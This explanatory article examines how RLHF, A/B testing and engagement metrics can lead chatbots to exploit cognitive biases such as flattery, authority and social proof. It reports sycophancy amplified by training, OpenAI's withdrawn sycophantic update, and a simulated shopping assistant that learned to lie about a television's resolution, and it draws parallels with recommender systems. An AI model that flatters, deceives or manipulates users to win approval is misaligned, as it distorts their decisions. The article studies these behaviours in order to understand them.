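# Do optimized chatbots learn to exploit specific cognitive biases without being trained to?

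## How chatbots are optimized, and what exploiting a bias would mean

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which write text one fragment at a time. Their makers keep adjusting these models long after a first version works, and much of the adjustment is based on how users react. Companies collect ratings and thumbs-up clicks, track how long conversations last and who returns the next day, and favour the versions that do well on these measures.

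People's reactions are an imperfect guide to quality, though, because praise, a scholarly-sounding citation or the first price they see can sway their judgment more than it should. A company that tunes a chatbot to win users' approval or increase how much they use it could therefore end up with one that flatters them or exploits another bias, without anyone asking for it. Whether that happens depends on how the tuning works.

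### How a language model becomes a chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining. They give a model trillions of fragments of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust it until it predicts each next fragment well. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a physics lecture or a sales letter, but it does not reliably answer questions.

Next comes fine-tuning on example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses written by people or existing models. Up to this point the model only imitates. The examples don't show which of two decent answers people would prefer.

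Preference data, which are human choices between alternative responses to the same prompt, fill that gap. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collects such data for the chatbot characters it offers on its platforms Instagram and WhatsApp. Annotators read a description of the character and the conversation so far, then rank alternative replies by how engaging they find them.

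Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. The usual method assigns every response a score, the reward, and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of preferring one response to the other. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for a prompt *x* and two responses *y* and *y′*:

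P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning. Suppose that raters pick the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60 times in 100. The best-fitting scores then put the flattering answer about 0.4 points ahead. The formula has no term for why the raters chose as they did, so the gap is the same whether their preference rests on good reasons or on a weakness.

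Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The chatbot writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its standard objective is to maximize

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

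Here π is the chatbot's new distribution of responses, and π_base is the base policy, its distribution before this round of training. The KL term measures how much the two distributions differ and penalizes larger differences. The number β sets the optimization pressure, with a larger β allowing the chatbot to move further from the base policy to increase its reward. Developers can get the same effect more simply by drawing several responses to each prompt and keeping only the one with the highest score. The more responses they draw, the greater the pressure.

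Real systems combine several rewards. OpenAI listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and said that their relative weights shape the final behaviour.

Finally, developers choose between finished versions by A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing the results. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to each version for a week. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Choosing versions this way is a form of optimization, even though the test changes nothing inside a chatbot. If more flattering versions tend to win, flattery will increase from release to release even where the reward model was neutral about it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raised a similar worry in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) about recommender systems, the programs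 that choose which posts or videos people see. They argued that repeated rounds of retraining and tuning on short-term measures might push a system towards manipulation over longer periods if that raises profits.

Bias in the feedback has many chances to enter, because production systems rarely go through these stages only once. Developers keep renewing the preference data and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook account of the method. Meta's team went through 15 versions of its characters, adding new user conversations in each round. Some developers also replace human raters with AI judges, which can pass on their own biases.

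### Approval signals and engagement signals

An approval signal records how much a person liked a response, such as a rating, a choice between two answers, or a thumbs-up. An engagement signal is a record of use that a company treats as a measure of success, such as conversation length or a return visit. The two are often correlated. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when the share of heart reactions in new Meta assistant users' first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher.

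Approval and engagement signals can also reward opposite behaviour. The same team trained a chatbot partly on predicted heart reactions, which people often leave as they end a conversation. The tuned versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations. Training on an engagement signal would discourage this. Nie and colleagues, for instance, built a model that predicts whether the user will write again within ten minutes, and a farewell scores badly on such a measure. Approval signals would presumably favour praise and agreement, and engagement signals whatever keeps people typing.

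Most products mix the two. The main reward for Meta's characters came from annotators' preferences, but the A/B tests measured engagement, meaning how regularly users were active during the week and how much the active ones used the product. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the launch did better than their predecessors on both measures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Users liked the version that won that month's A/B test more and were more likely to come back, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, validated or praised users where they needed correction.

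OpenAI's spokesperson told the two reporters that the company tracks return visits as a sign of usefulness. That is reasonable, but a visit out of habit or loneliness looks the same in the data.

### Biases and cues

A cognitive bias is a systematic way people's judgment departs from what the evidence or their own goals warrant. A cue is a feature of a text that can trigger a bias. The example sentences below are invented, but a chatbot could easily write any of them.

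| Lever | Cue | How judgment goes astray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | "Your business plan is sharper than most." | Pleasure at the praise raises the person's opinion of the plan, or of the advice that follows. |
| Authority | "Harvard researchers agree," with no research on the point | The name lends the claim more weight than the evidence gives it. |
| Social proof | "Most people choose this one." | The person treats popularity as proof that the choice suits them. |
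| Anchoring | "Courses like this can cost $2,000. Ours is $400." | The first number drags the estimate of a fair price upwards. |
| Framing | "90% of patients survive" in place of "10% die" | The same fact leads to a different decision. |
| Scarcity | "Only two places left." | Fear of missing out replaces the question of whether the place is worth having. |
| Curiosity gap | "One line in your CV puts recruiters off. Want to know which?" | The person stays to close the gap, whatever the answer is worth. |

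Any of these sentences can be appropriate, since a citation can be apt, praise can be deserved, and there may really be two places left. A bias is involved when the cue influences someone more than its content justifies, or influences them just as much when the content is empty. Counting cues in a chatbot's answers therefore doesn't measure bias in its users.

### The argument in four steps

The case that optimization leads chatbots to exploit biases consists of four premises.

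1. People's feedback favours responses that carry a certain cue, because the cue acts on a cognitive bias.
2. The reward inherits this preference: the reward model scores the cue highly, or the version that uses it more wins the A/B test.
3. Optimization makes the cue more frequent.
4. The cue then distorts the judgment of the people who use the chatbot.

Shapira and colleagues analysed mathematically how human feedback leads to sycophancy. In their account, optimization amplifies a slant already in the reward but cannot create one, so the slant must come from what people preferred. Their analysis does not depend on the details of the training algorithm.

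The process by which a chatbot learns to exploit a bias can fail at any step. Trained annotators with written guidelines may resist a cue that ordinary users reward. Developers can filter the data, as Nie and colleagues did by removing comparison pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis. Another reward may also counteract the bias. OpenAI believes that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until the April 2025 update weakened that signal.

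A chatbot that uses a cue more often does not necessarily distort users' judgment, though this is the easiest step to take for granted. A person can enjoy a compliment and click thumbs-up, then ignore the compliment when deciding whether to quit a job. To count as exploitation, the bias must affect the person's decision as well as the rating, and evidence about ratings does not establish that.

The argument does not depend on the chatbot wanting anything or knowing any psychology. Training raises the probability of whatever scored well, so a sentence that scored well because of anchoring gets the same boost as one that scored well because it was correct, even if the raters and developers have never heard of anchoring. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent, which are conflated in everyday talk of manipulation. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases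 its reward in training. It has intent, in their usage, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. The four-step argument requires an incentive and a training process that follows it, but not intent. An incentive alone is not enough, because with limited data or a short training run the system may never find the rewarded behaviour.

### Where a biased cue can come from

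A chatbot may use a biased cue because it copied the cue from human writing, because a designer asked for it, or by accident. The remaining possibility is learned exploitation, in which the chatbot uses a cue more often because the cue earns reward by acting on a bias, without anyone having specified it. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* make much the same distinctions. They apply the EU's ban on harmful manipulation to systems that manipulate people even though no human intended it, whether the systems learned the technique from their training data or from gaming human feedback. They exempt merely incidental manipulation, provided that the company took suitable precautions.

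Four tests help to tell the origins apart. Researchers can compare the chatbot before and after optimization, check whether the cue grows as optimization pressure rises, see whether it disappears when they change the reward, and check whether the chatbot uses it selectively on people who respond to it.

Han and colleagues nearly ran three of these tests at once. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions: zero, 0.1 or 0.3. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72%, 2.0% and 2.8% of responses, respectively. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward clearly produced the farewells, which nobody had asked for.

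But this falls short of exploiting a bias. People give hearts when they are already leaving, so the goodbye can accompany the heart without causing it, and the experiment provides no evidence that an out-of-place "bye" impairs anyone's judgment. Nie and colleagues noticed a related problem. Thumbs-up clicks often come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a reward model could learn to favour flattery because of its timing alone.

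A cue can also become more common during reinforcement learning without earning any reward itself. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, so that it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Another possible explanation is that the reward model favoured the cheerful wording that tends to surround emojis, which remained in the text it scored. In either case, comparing responses from before and after training would not show whether the emojis themselves had been rewarded.

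### A shopping assistant and plan B

A hypothetical phone company has an assistant that helps customers choose between plans A, B and C. The company tunes the assistant on thumbs-up clicks. After a few months, an employee notices that the assistant often writes "most people choose plan B".

Imitation is a mundane but likely explanation. Sales pages are full of such lines, and Carroll and colleagues think the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model is for the model to copy manipulative text in its training data. To test this, the employee can ask the version from before the tuning the same customer questions. If the old version used the sentence in 12% of its recommendations and the new one does too, the habit did not come from tuning on the ratings.

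Perhaps a marketing manager wrote "mention that B is our most popular plan" into the assistant's standing instructions. Then the assistant will stop saying it when someone deletes that line, but will keep saying it if only the reward changes. The case is harder if the manager put the request into the guidelines for paid raters. The assistant would then say it more often as optimization pressure increased and less often when the reward changed, just as it would if it had learned to exploit a bias. The employee could tell the two apart only by reading the guidelines.

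A chatbot can pick up a stock phrase by accident, for reasons unrelated to customers' biases. Training involves chance, and a second run with the data in a different order might well produce a different phrase. Accidents also include side effects of what raters reward. If raters reward short answers, and "most people choose plan B" is a short way to recommend something, the chatbot will use the sentence more often because it is short. Showing raters the same recommendation twice at equal length, once with the appeal to popularity and once with a neutral sentence, helps separate the effect of the appeal from the effect of length.

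In learned exploitation, customers who read the sentence feel reassured and click thumbs-up more often, whether or not plan B suits them. The reward model learns to score responses containing the sentence higher, so training makes it more common. As the company increases the weight on ratings, the share of recommendations containing the sentence might rise from 2% to 9% to 25%. Retraining with a reward that ignores the sentence but is otherwise unchanged should bring that share back to around 2%.

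The strongest sign of exploitation would be the assistant using the sentence selectively. It might write the sentence to hesitant customers, who find popularity reassuring, and send a price table to customers who ask about data allowances. Human sellers do this too, so the employee would want to see the selectivity increase with training before ruling out imitation. A lack of selectivity would prove little, because a sentence that works slightly on everyone earns reward without targeting.

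### Persuasion with facts, and the disputed line

The assistant could instead have written, "Plan B includes roaming in Spain, and you said you are going there in July." This may change the customer's mind just as effectively, and training on ratings may also make such sentences more common. But it gives the customer a fact they can check, which bears on their own goal and moves their judgment towards what the evidence warrants, so it is not exploitation. If the trip were cancelled, the sentence would no longer be persuasive, whereas an appeal to popularity would work as well as before.

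Beyond such clear cases, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Carroll and colleagues sorted the proposed definitions along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They consider covertness the best candidate for a necessary condition of manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The European Commission also counts techniques that people notice but cannot resist as manipulation. A countdown to the end of an offer might be an example, since many shoppers know what it is for.

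Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Some definitions require it, while others require only recklessness about the means used. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that if a definition leaves intent out altogether, a system that misleads someone once, while trying out responses at random, counts as a manipulator.

An accurate message can still exploit a bias. A person who wants to keep a friend off a plane can do it with accurate reports of recent crashes. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may work only through emotion, yet many people would hesitate to call the pictures manipulative. Making organ donation the default raises registration through inertia, which is arguably good but arguably undermines people's own deliberation. Judging harm also requires a baseline for what the person would have believed or done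 without the system, and any choice of baseline involves contested values.

The EU AI Act bans exploiting a bias only in some cases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate, and it applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. An assistant that learned to steer customers to a plan costing two euros more a month would be exploiting a bias but would almost certainly not violate this ban.

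The sentence about plan B may or may not exploit a bias. If it is false, it deceives customers. If most customers with similar habits did pick plan B, it is real evidence, and someone with no time to compare tariffs is right to give it some weight. But if they picked it only because the company lists it first, the sentence is accurate but provides almost no evidence about which plan is best, and it may still sway customers.

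## When optimization increases a biased cue

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically whether training makes a cue more common once a reward model favours it, and by how much. They studied one cue, agreement with a user's mistaken belief, but most of their algebra applies to any other cue, such as the sentence "most people choose plan B".

### How training reweights responses

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base). For a single prompt *x*, the KL term is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_base(*y* | *x*)) over responses *y* drawn from the new policy π. Because β divides the penalty, a larger β means more optimization pressure. Many papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so a larger value means less pressure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) does this, so its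 β corresponds to 1/β here.

The distribution that maximizes the objective has a simple form:

π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · exp(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

*Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If two responses were equally likely before training and one scores a point higher, it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and 7.4 times at β = 2. A response that had zero probability before training still has zero afterward.

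Now let *A*(*x*, *y*) be 1 if a response carries the cue and 0 if it does not. The cue's share of responses then changes by

Cov_base(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance, taken under the base policy, is positive if responses with the cue tend to have above-average values of exp(β*r*). Since *Z* is always positive, the sign of the covariance decides whether the cue becomes more or less common. Write *p* for the share of base responses that carry the cue, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the average of exp(β*r*) among responses with and without it. The same change is then

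*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

When optimization pressure is weak (small β), exp(β*r*) is close to 1 + β*r*, so the change is roughly β · *p*(1 − *p*) · Δ. Here Δ is the reward gap, the average reward of responses with the cue minus the average reward of those without it. The cue becomes more common if the gap is positive and rarer if it is negative. Effects on different prompts add up, so large gaps on a few prompts can outweigh small opposite gaps on many.

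The simpler method of drawing several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward is known as best-of-*N*, where *N* is the number of draws. Let *U*(*x*, *y*) be the share of base responses that score no higher than *y*. If no two responses tie for first place, the cue's share changes by

*N* · Cov_base(*A*, *U*^(*N*−1))

Only the ranking of the rewards matters, not their size. For large *N*, *U*^(*N*−1) is close to zero for all but the top-ranked responses, so the cue becomes more common if it is over-represented among them.

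### A worked example

Suppose that every response with the cue scores exactly 0.5 points more than every response without it. Raters who pick the response with the cue 62 times in 100 would produce a gap of about this size. Training then multiplies the odds of the cue by exp(0.5β).

| Share of responses with the cue before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 2 | After, β = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
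| 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.27% | 0.7% |

A mild preference among raters can thus turn an occasional habit into the usual one. The share can exceed 62%, the rate at which raters chose the cue, and it reaches 93% at β = 8.

The KL penalty does little to prevent a change like this. Moving the cue from 20% to 65% adds only about 0.5 to the KL term. Training runs in Wolf and colleagues' experiments reached 200 and more, although that total covers every change in the text.

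Best-of-*N* increases the cue faster in this example, because any response with the cue scores higher than any response without it, however small the gap. The share of responses with the cue rises from 20% to 59% with four draws and 97% with sixteen. Real rewards vary a great deal among responses with the cue and among those without it, so the two groups' scores overlap and the share rises more slowly.

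### Why rare cues need more than one push

At β = 4, the odds of the cue grow by a factor of 7.4 in both rows of the table. That is enough to put a common cue in most responses, but a cue that starts in one response in a thousand still appears in fewer than one in a hundred. Raising the rarer cue to half of all responses would require a β of about 14.

In practice the obstacle is greater than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that training gives every possible response its proper weight, but real reinforcement learning can only reward responses the chatbot writes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a hard competition problem. A model that had first seen the correct derivation soon solved the problem about 85% of the time, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely wrote a complete solution that could earn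 the reward.

That reward was all or nothing. A reward model gives every response a graded score, so a chatbot might gradually reach a rare tactic through milder versions that each score a little higher. For example, it might go from sometimes saying "good question" to saying "what a brilliant question". This gradual route seems less likely for a tactic that only works when complete, such as quoting an inflated price first and the real one three sentences later.

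Repeated rounds of training can also make a rare cue common. Suppose β = 4 and the gap is still 0.5. If each round starts from the chatbot the previous round produced, a cue that began at 0.1% rises to 0.7%, 5%, 29% and then 75%. If each round restarts from the original model, the share is 0.7% after every round.

Wolf and colleagues compared these two ways of starting a round. They simulated four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Chatbots that continued from the latest version drifted further from the original each round, and those that overfitted to the reward early on rarely recovered. Restarting from the original was the most robust choice. Fresh preference data also made the reward models more accurate from round to round, but the simulation treated the larger model's preferences as correct by definition. If real raters prefer a cue because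 of a bias, new data from them will contain the same preference.

Restarting does not help if the cue is already in the example answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One reward, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, scored responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and many mentions of goblins ended up in the example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

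An unintended reward gap caused references to goblins to spread through a commercial chatbot's responses, though such references aren't known to exploit human judgment. The case also suggests that reusing a chatbot's own text can have the same effect as repeated rounds of optimization.

### How raters' bias becomes a reward gap

Only mixed pairs, in which one response carries the cue and the other doesn't, can create a reward gap, because comparing two flattering responses or two plain ones gives no information about whether raters favour flattery. If *P* is the probability that raters choose the response with the cue in a mixed pair, then *B* is the average of the log-odds, log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), across mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the reward gap equals *B*, provided that some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly.

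A cue can therefore win most comparisons and still have a negative gap. Suppose nine in ten flattering responses contain a light compliment, and raters choose these over a plain response 60% of the time. The other one in ten gushes, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of the comparisons overall. But the light compliment has log-odds of +0.41 and the gushing −4.6, so the average is −0.09, because the rare, lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Such cases exist even if the cue wins 99% of the time.

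Real choices may not fit any set of scores. Preferences can run in a circle, with response *b* usually beating *d*, *d* beating *c*, and *c* beating *b*. In one such case that Shapira and colleagues constructed, *B* is positive but the fitted reward has a negative gap. They also prove a limit on how far the two can diverge:

Δ ≥ *B* − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the fitted reward's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs, and all real and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If those probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the formula subtracts 0.22. Raters who choose the cue 62% of the time would still produce a gap of at least 0.28. With an average error of five points, the formula no longer guarantees a positive gap.

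Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, perhaps because agreement seems kind. Raters might also share the user's mistake, so the team conjectures that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, though they did not test this. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are a riskier signal than the choices of annotators who judge responses to other people's prompts, because users who click are rating answers to their own questions.

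### Testing the prediction on agreement

To see how common positive gaps are, the same team took factual questions from standard tests and added a mistaken suggestion from the user. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges an answer the chatbot has already given. For each prompt, the team instructed a language model to write 64 responses supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. Three openly available reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

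Agreement had a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correction scored higher on most prompts, and the theory predicts that weak optimization would make the chatbot less sycophantic on those prompts.

The team checked this with best-of-*N*, drawing responses from a different model that was not told to agree with the user or correct them. As *N* grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

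This success was partly to be expected, because the reward model that had measured the gap also selected the responses. The prediction could still have failed, because the gap was measured on responses that other models wrote on request, and it was a difference between average scores, while best-of-*N* depends on the highest scores.

An RLHF-trained version of the same model was more sycophantic than the original across the full set of prompts. This result fits the theory less well, because most prompts had negative gaps. It could be explained by large positive gaps on a minority of prompts, or by that training having used a different reward from the three the team measured.

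The estimate of 30 to 40% is also rough. Instructions to support the user probably make the text warmer and more confident. Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length, so some of the gap may reflect style. A few prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### From agreement to other cues

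Shapira and colleagues tested only agreement. The reweighting formula and the covariance result hold for any feature of a response, so *A* could also mark a citation, a claim of popularity or a high first price. We can infer this from the algebra, but the algebra doesn't establish whether the reward gap is positive for each cue.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured something close to this gap for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattering agreement. They rewrote responses to add one feature at a time and counted how often reward models scored the altered version higher. This happened 89.5% of the time for lists and 60.1% of the time for length. These are win rates, not average gaps, so a few large losses could still make the average gap negative.

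In that study, however, the reward models' choice went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon. When only one of two responses in the preference data contained jargon, annotators chose that response only 54.4% of the time, so the reward models appear to have learned a much stronger preference than people have. Training on such a reward could fill a chatbot's answers with jargon, but that would be an error in the reward model, not exploitation of a human bias. To establish exploitation, researchers need to find the preference in people as well as in the reward.

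### What makes a cue learnable

The formulas also imply that a chatbot can learn to use a cue only if the cue fits inside the text that the reward covers. If raters judge one response at a time, the chatbot can learn to add a compliment or a citation, but not to quote a high price on Monday to make Thursday's offer look cheap, because neither response contains the whole tactic. If a company rewards whole conversations, or return visits a week later, the chatbot could learn longer tactics.

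In the idealized analysis, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) means that the base policy must already use the cue in some responses to each prompt and not in others. If a chatbot always praised novelists and never accountants, training would have no variation to select from on either kind of prompt. In real models, a habit learned on one kind of prompt can appear on another, as the spread of the goblins shows. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that new data can also enable a model to produce responses it never produced before.

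Timing also matters, because the cue must affect people before they give feedback, and any disappointment must come later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed this with a shopping assistant whose customers were simulated by another language model. When customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but lowered the real value of their purchases, until they would have been better off buying nothing. For example, the assistant learned to claim falsely that a television had the resolution the customer wanted. When customers gave feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out, training improved both measures. Such deception need not involve a bias, but the same timing would favour a cue that makes a bad choice feel good for a few minutes. Later feedback would help less if customers never discover that another plan would have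 been cheaper.

Finally, the cue becomes more common only if no other reward outweighs its advantage. When developers combine several rewards, the total reward gap is the weighted sum of the individual gaps. Suppose that flattery has a gap of −0.3 in the main reward and +1 in a reward for predicted thumbs-up clicks. Flattery then becomes more common under weak optimization pressure once the second reward has more than 30% of the weight of the first. Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company said that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Developers can also deliberately penalize a cue, and Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from becoming more common.

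### Imperfect training and strong pressure

The theory describes a reward model with unlimited data and a chatbot that reaches the exact optimum, neither of which exists. Wolf and colleagues used a penalty of 0.0001, which corresponds to a β of 10,000 here. With rewards of ordinary size, a chatbot at the exact optimum would almost always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Training that stops after a few thousand steps presumably ends far short of that. The formulas are therefore better for predicting whether a cue will become more common than how common it will be after a given training run.

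Strong optimization pressure can even reverse the direction of the change, because exp(β*r*) gives more and more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that every response with the cue scores 1. Of the responses without it, 99 in 100 score 0 and one in 100, perhaps an unusually clear correction, scores 3. Responses with the cue then score 0.97 higher on average. If 20% of responses have the cue before optimization, that share rises to 36% at β = 1 but falls below 1% at β = 4, where the rare responses that score 3 make up most of the output.

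The reverse can also happen, and is more worrying. In the example with light compliments and gushing, the reward gap was slightly negative, so very weak pressure makes flattery rarer. But at β = 1, flattery rises from 20% to 25% of responses, because training makes light compliments more common while almost eliminating gushing. A company that measured only the average gap would wrongly expect less flattery, and people are least likely to notice the kind that increased.

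*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a similar competition between correct and incorrect answers. If the rewards of incorrect answers vary widely enough, drawing more responses eventually makes the selected answer worse, because the highest rewards go to incorrect answers. The analysis covers problems with checkable solutions and has not yet been extended to open-ended conversation.

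Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a more extreme case, in which rewards have heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In that case, a chatbot can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, and the KL penalty does not prevent this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-*N* avoids the severe form of the problem under a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the polished compliment is probably the more realistic concern.

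## What recommender systems learned from clicks and viewing time

The formulas for RLHF predict that a cue will spread if people's feedback rewards it, but not which cues people reward. Recommender systems, which have a much longer history, provide evidence on that. Companies have trained them to increase clicks, viewing time and other engagement signals without specifying what kind of content should do so.

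### How a click becomes a ranking

A ranking system learns from records of what users did with earlier posts. For each new post, it predicts how likely a particular user is to react in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The system then combines its predictions into a single score. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give the formula that the image-sharing site Pinterest uses:

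*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*x*)

Here *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the predicted probability of reaction *i* to item *x*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the company gives that reaction. The highest-scoring items go to the top of the feed, and users' reactions to them become new training data.

If angry posts have drawn more replies in the past, the system will predict more replies to the next angry post and move it up, even though the formula has no term for anger.

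Clicks also depend on the ranking. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024) explain in their overview of cognitive biases in recommendation that people are more likely to choose items at the top of a list and those they can see many others have clicked. A system trained on such clicks may keep an item at the top partly because it was already there.

### When clicks and wishes diverge

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. When a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, the host refills it, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

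Their model splits each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Each item has a probability *p* of drawing system 1 straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gains *v* from an average item while it remains interested, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. For someone who uses the platform, the expected number of items per visit, *T*, and the expected net benefit, *S*, are

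*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second term in each formula covers the items that the person consumes after system 2 would rather have left. If *S* would be negative, the person stops visiting. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the formulas give these values:

| Probability that an item draws the user on (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
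| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that maximized session length would move down the table until visits were worth nothing to the user. If it went one step further, the user would quit, after a long period in which the engagement figures had only improved. The platform could also have reached eight items per visit by holding system 2's interest for longer (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.875). The net benefit would be 8 instead of 2, but the session lengths would look the same.

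The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, but it mistakenly treats their behaviour as proof of what they want. Impulsive appeal isn't always harmful. If the content that appeals to impulse is also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before they diverge. The model assumes that people's forward-looking preferences are their real ones, a value judgment that not everyone would accept about their own free time.

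### Do rushed choices produce more biased rankings?

If impulse is the problem, systems that learn from quick choices should pick up more bias than systems that learn from slow ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity*, using people's tendency to favour their own group. They showed 981 participants film recommendations from strangers and randomly assigned the strangers' names, which signalled race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes to choose four films, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

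Participants picked 17.8% of the films that members of another group recommended. Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained a separate ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The one trained on unhurried choices placed own-group recommendations about one position higher than the others, and the one trained on hurried choices placed them 2.7 positions higher.

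A second experiment, with 753 white men, was less clear. Own-group favouritism was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices again showed the larger slant, at 3.3 positions against 1.9 for the one trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the randomness in individual choices, which makes a slight slant easier to detect, and that ranking then magnifies it. This is plausible, but training would also turn a chance difference between the two sets of choices into a consistent slant. Agan (2025) registered a plan for a larger repeat with about 1,600 white men. It can reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points between hurried and unhurried favouritism, so it could miss an effect as small as the 1.7 points found in the first experiment.

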